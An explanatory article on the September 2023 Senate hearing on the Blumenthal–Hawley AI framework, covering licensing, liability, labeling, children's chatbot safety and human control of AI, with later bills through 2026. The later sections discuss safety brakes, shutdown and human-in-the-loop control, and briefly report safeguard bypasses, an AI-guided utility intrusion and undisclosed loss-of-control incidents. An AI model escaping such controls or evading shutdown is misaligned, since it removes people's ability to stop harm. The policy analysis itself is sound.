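# Brad Smith and Bill Dally at the September 2023 Senate hearing on AI legislation

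## The hearing and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On September 12, 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about what a federal law on artificial intelligence (AI) should contain. The witnesses were Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft; William (Bill) Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. They could respond to a short outline for an AI law that the subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had published four days earlier. Much of the discussion concerned licenses for AI developers, human control over AI systems, and control over chips and data centers.

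Senator Blumenthal's office announced the hearing in *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as the third on AI by the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The subcommittee had heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in May and discussed principles for regulation in July. The September hearing was meant to move from principles to legislation. It was held in public, which mattered to Hawley. The next day Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was to bring industry leaders and senators together behind closed doors. Smith was also due to attend that forum, and Hawley thanked him for first answering questions in front of the press, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Five other senators attended the hearing: the Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Mazie Hirono and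 Jon Ossoff, and the Republicans John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn.

Nvidia and Microsoft occupied different points in the AI supply chain. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel, were first made for video games and had become the standard hardware for training AI. Dally said more than 40,000 companies used Nvidia's platforms. Microsoft rented out computing power, sold access to OpenAI's models, and used them in its own products, including the chatbot Bing Chat. Smith described Microsoft as both a developer, which builds AI models, and a deployer, which puts them to use. Almost any rule the senators wrote would therefore apply to one of the two firms, so Smith and Dally were testifying about their own employers' future obligations.

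### An outline in five parts

The senators' text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published under the heading "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", is a few paragraphs of proposals for Congress.

The framework's first part would create an independent oversight body. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with it. To hold a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on employment, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

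The framework would also let the oversight body and private plaintiffs take AI companies to court when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that the law recognizes. Congress would directly prohibit some harms already under way: explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

The framework's national security section proposes export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights.

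The framework's transparency section would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them in another technical way, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious failures.

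The last part concerns consumers and children. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would need "safety brakes", including notice to the people affected and a right to human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data. The framework also calls for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but does not define them.

The outline contains no thresholds, penalties or budget, and does not define what counts as a high-risk use. Blumenthal told the hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism. Smith's main suggestion was that the framework should also help government use AI to improve its services. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. Kennedy thought this was premature. He said Congress was not nearly ready to write "a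 bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose" and was more likely to take baby steps.

Kennedy's forecast has held up better. No bill turned the whole framework into law that year. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Blumenthal and Hawley were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, by then on a narrower bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.

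### Section 230

The liability part of the framework addressed Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. A social network can invoke it when a user posts a libel. Whether a chatbot company can invoke it is open to argument, because a chatbot composes its own answers, though from patterns learned from other people's writing. The senators wanted Congress to settle the matter by "clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I.", which would have denied the shield to every chatbot company.

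In his written testimony for Microsoft, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) urged Congress to replace Section 230 with rules better suited to AI. His position was close to the senators', but removing the shield would leave AI companies exposed to ordinary lawsuits, whereas replacing it could create a new set of protections. Smith did not describe the rules he had in mind. The senators had already put their version into a separate bill in June 2023, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

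### Hartzog on half measures

Hartzog objected to how governments and companies had approached AI until then. He argued that transparency, bias mitigation and ethical principles were all worth having, but "they are only half measures".

Hartzog argued that transparency does not produce accountability by itself, because a harmful system can go on doing harm even when people fully understand it. People easily agree that AI should be fair, but they have great trouble agreeing on what fairness means. Even a system that works equally well on everyone may only be "a more effective tool that the powerful can use to dominate, manipulate, and discriminate". For example, making facial recognition more accurate across all groups also makes it better for surveillance of all groups. Ethical principles fail because companies have no incentive to give up profit. Hartzog was equally wary of audits, assessments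 and certifications, which he thought industry turns into box-checking.

He made three recommendations. Lawmakers should regulate how AI systems are designed, and give up the idea that a technology is neutral until somebody misuses it. The law already has tools for this, such as the rule that makes manufacturers liable for defective designs. Lawmakers should also limit abuses of power directly, through duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies cannot bargain away, and through firm limits on the reuse of personal data. Finally, they should stop treating AI as inevitable and ask whether some systems should exist. He would have banned emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring.

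Before Hartzog spoke, Smith had told the senators that Hartzog was right and that this was no time for half measures. When Blumenthal then asked whether licensing and an oversight body would suffice, Smith called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but insufficient on its own. He said every agency that enforces the law would need to learn to assess AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, should keep approving drugs and develop the expertise to judge AI's role in them.

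That reply addresses which agencies should act, but Hartzog had asked what they should forbid, and there was less agreement on that than it seemed. Smith's written testimony supports licenses, testing, labeling and the enforcement of existing law, but proposes no ban on any category of AI system. Hirono noticed that "half measure" was vague and asked what it meant. Smith replied that the term needed defining, but that surely everyone could agree half measures were not good enough. Hartzog later defined a half measure as a necessary but insufficient step that gives the illusion of having done enough and leaves the business model and its financial incentives unchanged. By that definition, much of the framework's transparency part would be a half measure on its own. Hartzog nonetheless praised the senators for using many tools at once, and the liability provisions come closest to what he wanted.

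### The White House commitments

On the day of the hearing, Nvidia and seven other companies joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, an example of the approach Hartzog distrusted. The administration had launched the commitments on July 21 with a first group of companies that included Microsoft.

Smith's testimony summarizes the White House's voluntary AI commitments under safety, security and trust. Companies promised to have testers probe their most advanced models for dangerous behavior before release (red teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity, reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, and study the risks to society. The commitments applied to models more capable than GPT-4 and others already on the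 market, so they largely excluded the products in use in 2023.

Klobuchar asked what Nvidia had done so far. Dally described software called NeMo Guardrails, which blocks inappropriate prompts and intercepts offensive answers, and "cards" that state where a model came from and what data went into it. Nvidia also tested some models for bias, for instance to check that a model did not assume every doctor was a man. These are sensible engineering practices for transparency and bias mitigation, which Nvidia adopted voluntarily. Smith wrote that the risks of the most capable models were too important to leave to self-regulation alone.

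### Labels and elections

Kennedy asked whether a person who receives content from "a robot" has a right to know it. All three witnesses said yes, with reservations. Smith made an exception for writing that a person drafts with AI's help and then makes their own, much as senators do not announce which paragraphs of a speech their staff wrote. Hartzog thought it depended on context but, when Kennedy pressed him, said "yes" in many contexts.

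The witnesses were more divided on whether people should also know who owns the robot. Dally said he would probably want to know but doubted that the law should require it. Smith generally favored disclosure but pointed out that the Federalist Papers first appeared under a pseudonym, and Hartzog agreed that some anonymous speech deserves protection. Kennedy had a bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would require both disclosures.

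Klobuchar wanted to go beyond labels for elections. That same day she, Hawley and Senators Chris Coons and Susan Collins had introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, with an exception for satire. Hartzog supported clearly prohibiting such advertisements, within the limits of the First Amendment. Dally called banning AI-generated speech "a dangerous precedent" and preferred disclosure. He said two techniques could work together. A camera or recorder attaches a digital signature to genuine footage so that others can verify its origin, and a watermark identifies synthetic material.

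Smith considered a harder case, in which someone uses AI to insert different words into a real video of a presidential candidate. He leaned toward having companies relabel the video rather than take it down, because he thought removing it would make them censors. He made an exception for foreign governments, which in his view have no First Amendment protection when they interfere in American elections. Blumenthal agreed about foreign governments but worried that campaigns move in minutes and hours, so a label added days later would be of little use.

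### Jobs

Hirono asked which jobs AI would eliminate. Smith guessed taking orders at a fast-food drive-through, as he had first done in print four years earlier, and said the work involved no creativity. Hawley returned to this answer. Such a job is often a young person's first, and he feared that people in technology see no value in work they consider uncreative. Blue-collar wages had been flat for decades, and he did not want AI to become "the latest accelerant of that trend".

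Smith replied that he had made a prediction and had not called it good news. He then conceded much of Hawley's case, saying that digital technology had widened the economic divide since the 1990s, with real incomes rising for college graduates and falling for people with a high school diploma or less. He hoped AI would make less educated workers more productive and that they would receive some of the gains as pay. He cited a Dutch bank's trial in which one AI-equipped screen replaced six terminals on a call-center desk, so the employee could focus more on the customer. He also expected labor to be scarce, since the US working-age population would grow by only about a million between 2020 and 2025.

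Hawley still had no answer about who would make sure that workers got their share. The framework did not make anyone responsible for this. It required the oversight body to report on employment but gave it no power over employment. Blumenthal proposed training for skilled trades, which he thought some other institution might have to provide.

### Children and chatbots

The sharpest exchange was about Bing Chat's minimum age. After some hesitation, Smith accepted that it was 13. Hawley asked him to commit on the spot to raising it and adding an age check that parents could rely on. Smith declined, joking that his colleagues did not like him to make news without talking to them first, and offered to discuss the right age later.

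Smith defended the product by describing its safety system. A classifier, a program that sorts incoming questions, flags those about subjects such as suicide or bombs. Instructions that he called metaprompts then stop the chatbot from answering and may direct the user to mental health support. Hawley reminded him of the New York Times journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife earlier that year. Smith answered that only 20,000 people had access at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day. Hawley said, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," and objected to learning from failures after they had happened.

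Smith's best argument was that banning use by anyone under 18 would deprive an eighth grader of help with algebra. But his example was a digital textbook planned in South Korea with an AI tutor for math, coding and English, and Hawley was right that Bing Chat was different. When Smith said he was not asking for trust, since "that's why you have a licensing obligation", Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

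The two senators returned to the subject with the GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions (chatbots that offer emotional company) for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and hold no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly give minors access to chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide. According to its full title, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would also require the age verification that Hawley had asked Smith for. Blumenthal traced the bill directly to the work on the framework, in remarks his office published with *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The bill is narrower than Hawley's demand in 2023, which covered every use of Microsoft's chatbots by anyone under 18, so it would restrict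 Smith's algebra student less. Civil liberties and privacy groups still consider its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). By June it was on the Senate's calendar awaiting a floor vote, the last step the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists for the *GUARD Act*. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee in August advanced four other child-safety proposals, some on chatbots, that conflicted with a package the House had already passed and several senators had called "toothless".

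States have moved faster than Congress. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported in late October that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. New York had just banned a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18, starting January 1, and California had passed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

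## Licensing: who would need permission, and for what

Smith endorsed licensing more warmly than any other part of the framework. A license would require registration, risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, incident reporting and audits.

In the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, these conditions apply to the company. The outline does not require the oversight body to examine individual models and approve or reject them. Read literally, it means a developer with satisfactory programs could release one model after another on the same license. Smith wanted something stricter, but his two descriptions of it do not quite match. He first compared the license to a driver's license, which is issued to a person, and later to the certification of a new aircraft, which covers a product. He developed only the aircraft comparison in any detail.

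### Smith's three layers

In his written testimony, Smith divided AI technology into three layers and proposed different duties for each.

The top layer consists of applications that people use directly, such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat. For these, Smith mainly wanted the authorities to enforce existing law. Banks are already barred from discriminating by race or gender in mortgage decisions, whether or not they use AI, so Congress would not need to pass a new law. Regulators and courts would have to learn how to apply statutes that mostly predate AI.

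The models that power these applications form the middle layer. Most of them do a single job, such as translating text, and Smith thought they needed no new legislation. He proposed a license for the developers of "highly capable" models, which handle a wide range of tasks and whose behavior is hard to predict. The bottom layer is the cloud infrastructure that these models run on, and its operators would need a separate license.

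Smith was less clear about whether applications would need a license. He opens his written testimony by supporting the framework's licensing of both models and uses, but his detailed proposals include no license for applications. At the hearing he explicitly asked for licenses for "uses in high-risk scenarios", and told Ossoff that a scenario is high-risk if a decision could affect privacy, civil liberties or children. The difference is large because far more organizations use AI to make decisions about people than build frontier models. No senator asked him which version Microsoft supported.

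He set three goals for the frontier-model license:

- **Safety and security.** Internal and external experts would test a model extensively before release. Developers might also have to announce large training runs in advance and look specifically for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities.
- **Cooperation between developers and regulators.** Developers would share important findings promptly. Regulators might limit a model's deployment according to its risk, and monitoring would continue after release.
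- **International recognition.** A system that one country had evaluated as safe could qualify as safe in another, much as an airplane can fly from Brussels to New York "without being re-fitted over the Atlantic".

### A license to deploy

Ossoff pressed for the detail a statute would need, asking whether "the licensed entity" would be the company that trains a model, the one that sells access to it, or the one that buys it. Smith thought the answer might vary, "but mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy".

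Smith's phrase "license to deploy" was ambiguous, since Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. Ossoff therefore asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared it to aviation, where Boeing builds a plane and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines. The developer would therefore need the license before releasing a model. Microsoft, like United, would not need this license to use another company's certified model.

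Smith gave the example of a future "GPT-12", whose developer might have to tell an independent authority when the training run began and ended, as a company might when building a new commercial airplane. The developer would follow emerging best practices on how to train the model, what to test and which harms to address. The model would then have to be certified as safe and licensed before anyone could use it. To keep the government from slowing everything down, Smith proposed combining industry standards, national regulation and some international coordination. He said civil aviation had worked this way since the 1940s.

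Smith's license would apply at a later stage than the framework's. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the framework as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to companies that held licenses. Under Smith's version, a company could train such a model without a license, perhaps after notifying the authority, and would need permission only to release it, so a model kept for the company's own use would never need certification. This gap has since become more important. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They wanted independent evaluators to examine models before companies deployed them, whether internally or externally.

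The aviation analogy works best for international recognition, where there is a real precedent. It is weaker for testing. Engineers know what an airplane is for and can list most of the ways it might fail, but Smith himself wrote that the outer limits of a frontier model's capabilities "can only be determined in practice", for example through controlled releases to users. An inspector could not certify capabilities that appear only after release. Monitoring afterward would help, but it would make the license a form of continuing supervision, with a less decisive initial check than Smith's comparison suggests. Blumenthal mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX to show that other countries follow America's lead on aircraft safety, but the FAA had certified that plane before it crashed, so certification does not guarantee safety even in aviation.

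### The small model that could design a virus

Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover only the most powerful models at a given time or every model above a capability threshold. Smith called this one of the critical questions and gave an example that made it harder to answer.

Smith supposed that GPT-4 can do 10,000 things really well. He said such a model is expensive to create and fairly easy to regulate, because there are only "1, or 2, or 10" of them. But an academic at Hartzog's university might build an open-source model, which anyone can download and modify, that does only four things well. It would need less data and fewer Nvidia chips. Smith said it would need safety controls too if someone could use it to create the next virus to spread around the planet.

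The example does not fit his own scheme, because a model that does four things is not a frontier model in his sense and its developer would not need a license. Congress could base the license on danger instead of general capability, but then a regulator would have to know what a model can do before deciding whether to require testing. Smith acknowledged the problem and said the framework at least began to define the question.

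Smith answered that Microsoft was trying to build safety systems into its data centers so that open-source models running there could not be used for that kind of harm. This could work while a model stays in such a data center, but small models are the easiest for a malicious user to run elsewhere.

### Dally's case for regulating applications

Dally told Ossoff that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive, and that people could train models in data centers anywhere in the world. So he thought a government could effectively regulate how people use and deploy a model, but would struggle to regulate its creation, "because if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else". He also wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to deploy models without huge barriers, so that the US would stay ahead.

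Dally concluded that the rules should depend on the application. A mistake by a model that determines a medical procedure could kill a patient, while a mistake by one that controls a building's temperature would waste some power or make the occupants uncomfortable.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), Dally pointed out that driving, flying, medicine, banking, engineering and legal services already require licenses. He wrote that AI-enabled services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". Speaking to the senators, he said that such services "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary". He thus added certification but weakened "should" to "could", and he did not say who would decide when the requirements were necessary. The written version is the better one to cite as evidence that Dally supported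 licensing, though he meant licenses for services, not for models.

Dally used the term "frontier models" only for future systems that would "vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today", and excluded ChatGPT and Llama by name. The framework, by contrast, named GPT-4 as a model whose developer should register. Dally wrote that developers should not release frontier models before they are safe and reliable, but he proposed no authority to check. He said the thousands of startups working on foundational models could and should be "regulated as any other business".

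Dally's approach suits harms caused by mistakes, because a health regulator, for example, can easily find a hospital and inspect what it does. It works less well for Smith's example of a virus, because someone who misuses a model in secret will not apply for a license. Dally's point that a model fits on a USB drive also weakens his own conclusion, since a model that is easy to carry is hard to control after release as well as before. For the largest models, training may even be easier to observe than use, because it requires many chips in one place. In that case, Dally's reply that developers would move abroad depends on whether they could get the chips there.

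Ossoff asked how, without international law and an inconceivable level of surveillance, anyone could police a small but dangerous model on a device that might not be online. Hartzog agreed that there were limits to what the authorities could know, and worried that trying to capture the entire chain of AI would create unprecedented surveillance. Smith expected like-minded governments to coordinate before any global effort.

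### Objections to licensing

Large companies can turn a license to their advantage. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address the risk that regulators will favor firms that may later hire them, but not the cost of compliance. Tests, audits and reports are a minor expense for Microsoft but could be prohibitive for a startup, so a license might protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Smith acknowledged this danger. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he warns Ossoff against a license that only a few big companies could obtain. He also did not want to require licenses from people who didn't need them. His proposal's narrow scope limits the problem, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. This defense would weaken if the requirement were extended toward covering the university model, because each extension would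 include more small developers.

Smith's testimony lists the effect of licensing on open-source developers among the details that Congress should consider deeply, but does not resolve it. Several duties in his scheme assume that the developer can still monitor the model or restrict who uses it after release. A developer who publishes the model's parameters gives up that control. A regulator would then have to judge, before publication, everything that others might later do with the model. Exempting open models would avoid this, but it would also exempt the university model that worried Smith.

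Even supporters of the framework thought it needed thresholds. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued that risk management cannot be optional when nobody can predict what future AI will do. But it called for specific legal criteria for which high-risk systems need a license, and for the oversight body to adjust those criteria as it learned more. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also saw a need to define key elements before the government could license AI developers properly.

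Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that she found the framework refreshing but doubted that one body could know enough about self-driving cars, health care and housing to oversee AI in all of them. "That's where I get a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea," she said. Smith largely agreed, so he wanted existing agencies to judge AI in their own fields. Blumenthal replied that a central body was still needed to adapt existing rules and write new ones. Lenhart's objection would be much weaker if the central body handled general-purpose models and other agencies handled applications, but the framework also puts high-risk uses under the new body.

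### Federal proposals in 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal answered several of these questions in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced on September 29, 2025, and sought a vote on in September 2026. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems, in which experts would try to break through safeguards as a sophisticated attacker would. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model parameters. Those who did not comply could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Publishing an open-source model would count as deployment.

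Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described this as a requirement for government clearance, which overstates it. A developer must take part in the program, but the bill does not require the developer's system to pass the tests. The department would report the risks it found and would have no stated power to forbid the release. The bill is therefore weaker than the license Smith described in 2023, and it omits the framework's independent agency and the license for high-risk uses. It could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on "licensing requirements".

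Unlike the framework, the bill sets a threshold, covering systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A fixed amount of computing is an imperfect guide to capability, because more efficient training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary's plan for permanent oversight to allow for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, so the threshold would change more slowly than the technology.

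The two senators wrote in their letter asking for a vote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump opposed them. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

Trump's administration had nevertheless moved toward oversight. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, but in June Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan read the order as a shift toward vetting the most powerful models, at least for national security. Until then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested models only when developers volunteered them.

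Days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, large frontier developers would have to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before they released new models, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its main check would be twice-yearly audits by licensed private "independent verification organizations", with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers would not need a license, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the draft would give no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

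A group of senators then considered such a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Under one option, reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

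A license keeps a model off the market until the developer obtains approval, whereas a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless the government intervenes. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by September 29, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

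Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act proposed full licensing again in December 2026. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act by two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, which would close the gap in Smith's license to deploy, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

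Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the United States now has something close to a licensing system for frontier models, without a law that sets out who needs approval, what the tests are or how a company can appeal.

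## Keeping AI under human control

A license settles whether a company may release a model, but it does little about a system that passes its tests and then misbehaves a year later while running a power grid. Smith and Dally both told the senators that people could keep control of such systems. Smith wanted legal safeguards so that the threat of losing control would "remain part of science fiction", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, while Dally thought uncontrollable AI was already science fiction.

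### Smith's safety brakes

Smith's written testimony draws on the history of elevator safety. As buildings grew taller, people worried about what would happen if the cables failed. Elisha Otis developed a brake that caught the car before it fell, and city building codes soon required one in every elevator. Governments also require circuit breakers in buildings, emergency brakes on school buses and collision avoidance systems in airplanes. Smith concluded from these cases that suppliers should install a backup safety system wherever a failure could do widespread harm, and that people should be able to use it.

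Smith's examples differ in how much they depend on a person. Otis's brake and the circuit breaker work automatically, faster than anyone could react. A school bus driver has to notice the danger and apply the emergency brake, so Smith added that drivers need training. He did not specify which kind an AI system should have, since the brake would vary with the system and its use.

He did not want brakes on everything. Regulators would define a class of AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and at first they could focus on highly capable systems that meet four criteria:

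- They make decisions or take actions that affect large-scale networks.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They operate at least semi-autonomously.
- Their failure would carry a significant risk of large-scale harm.

A system would have to meet all four conditions. One that directs a city's traffic signals probably would. A chatbot would not, and software that moves money between banks probably would not either, however much damage it could do, because nothing physical depends directly on it. Smith acknowledged that few AI systems in 2023 had the kind of control he described, but he thought lawmakers should start on the rules before such systems became common.

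The Blumenthal–Hawley framework used "safety brakes" to mean notice to people affected by AI decisions and a right to human review. Someone refused a loan could learn that an AI system was involved and ask a person to reconsider. Such a review can correct a single decision after the fact, but it would not let a utility switch off a faulty grid controller. Smith wanted a way to stop a machine while it is running. He blurred this difference when he wrote that the framework recognized the role of safety brakes.

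### The four duties on an electrical grid

Smith's examples at the hearing were the electrical grid, the water supply and all the self-driving cars on the road. His written testimony sets out four duties. To illustrate them, suppose a utility lets an AI system balance electricity supply and demand across a region. The system signals power plants to raise or lower their output, and opens and closes switches on the lines.

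Regulators define the class, and this system clearly belongs in it. It acts on a large network and physical equipment without waiting for approval of each command, and its failure could black out several cities. A program that only drafts the utility's maintenance schedule would be harder to classify, since its mistakes would affect the grid through the people who follow the schedule.

Smith wanted developers to build every brake to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate the AI system if it behaved in unintended ways. On a power grid, a brake could compare each command with the safe limits of the equipment, block any command that would overload a line, and take the system offline if such commands continued. Engineers know those limits well. It is much harder to detect commands that are each within the limits but together leave the region short of reserve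 power.

The utility, as the deployer, would have to test and monitor the system periodically and prove that its staff could operate the brake. In practice, staff would hold drills in which they disconnect the AI system and run the grid without it. This may be the most expensive duty to keep up, because a utility that relies on AI every day has less and less reason to employ people who can manage without it.

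The system would run only in a data center whose operator has a license and whose design allows a second intervention if the utility's own brake fails. Smith told Ossoff that there should be safety systems at "one, two, or all three levels", meaning the model, the application and the data center. Several brakes are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If all three relied on the same faulty sensor, all three would miss the same problem.

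The elevator analogy is also imperfect because a stopped elevator holds its passengers safely until help arrives, while a power grid cannot safely stop. Supply has to match demand continuously, so other software or human operators must take over as soon as the AI system goes offline. Smith's duties do not include providing a replacement, and without one the brake could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

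### Dally's argument from connections

Some people feared that frontier models would develop into artificial general intelligence, AI with a person's breadth of ability, and escape human control. Dally's written statement rejects this with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a software program, which takes an input and produces an output.
2. The output can affect only the things to which it is connected.
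3. People choose those connections.
4. People therefore decide how much power an AI system has.
5. An AI system cannot seize power that nobody gave it, so "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality".

Dally gave the example of an AI system trained to answer questions, which might explain how to fly an airplane but could not take control of one. He concluded that people "can keep a human in the loop for any activity we wish", meaning that a person would have to act before the system's output could have an effect.

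Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true" and asked how to prevent it. He had taken Dally to mean that autonomous AI was science fiction. Dally clarified that he had meant general AI that gets out of control, and that autonomous vehicles were already in use. He said any really critical application should have a person between the AI system's output and the harm it could do, so that AI would not shut down the power grid or "cause airplanes to fall out of the sky".

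The correction creates a problem for Dally's rule. He wanted a person in the loop whenever "grievous harm" was possible, and a car can do grievous harm. Yet a fully autonomous vehicle is designed to brake and steer without human approval. Either such vehicles break the rule, or a person who sets the destination and could perhaps intervene counts as being in the loop, in which case the rule guarantees much less.

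Dally also conceded in his written statement, though not aloud, that frontier models "may possess unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities", so developers should be especially careful with them. A few paragraphs later he wrote that an AI system "can do only what we train it to do". These claims are hard to reconcile unless training can produce abilities that nobody intended. The argument therefore has to rest on developers limiting what a model is connected to, which they can do even if nobody can be sure of its capabilities.

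That part of the argument is sound. A program with no path to a power line cannot switch it off, however intelligent it is, and somebody has to build the path. But this does not show that people will choose the connections well, know everything a connection leads to, or notice when something has gone wrong. Dally partly recognized this when he said control would last "as long as we're, you know, careful". He left out that condition in concluding that uncontrollable AI is science fiction.

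### Speed, shutdown and commercial pressure

A human reviewer is most useful when there is time to think. For example, a doctor can reject an AI system's treatment plan before anyone acts on it. If an AI system sends the grid hundreds of commands a minute, the utility has to slow it to the reviewer's pace or accept that the reviewer will approve commands without really checking them. An automatic brake does not have to wait for a reviewer, so Smith's proposal suits the grid better than Dally's. People would still have to decide in advance what the brake should treat as abnormal.

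An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows the value of such preparation. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos described it to senators in September 2026, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that ran the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had already replaced its default passwords. Gaudette also said that many small and midsize American utilities lacked the staff, money and visibility to monitor their networks effectively. Smith's third duty would require such utilities to monitor an AI system as well.

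Shutting down an AI system can itself do harm, and the harm grows as more people depend on the system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, after researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month. The episode supports Dally in one respect, since people could still turn the models off. But doing so also cut off customers whom the government had no wish to restrict. An operator who expects that much disruption may wait too long to shut a system down.

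Companies also have strong reasons to connect AI systems to more things. In his written statement, Dally predicts that AI will "add intelligence to" factories, transportation and power grids, then a few pages later uses the power grid as an example of something a question-answering system cannot affect. His example fitted the chatbots of 2023. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described the change since then as a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", in a statement quoted by CFO Dive.

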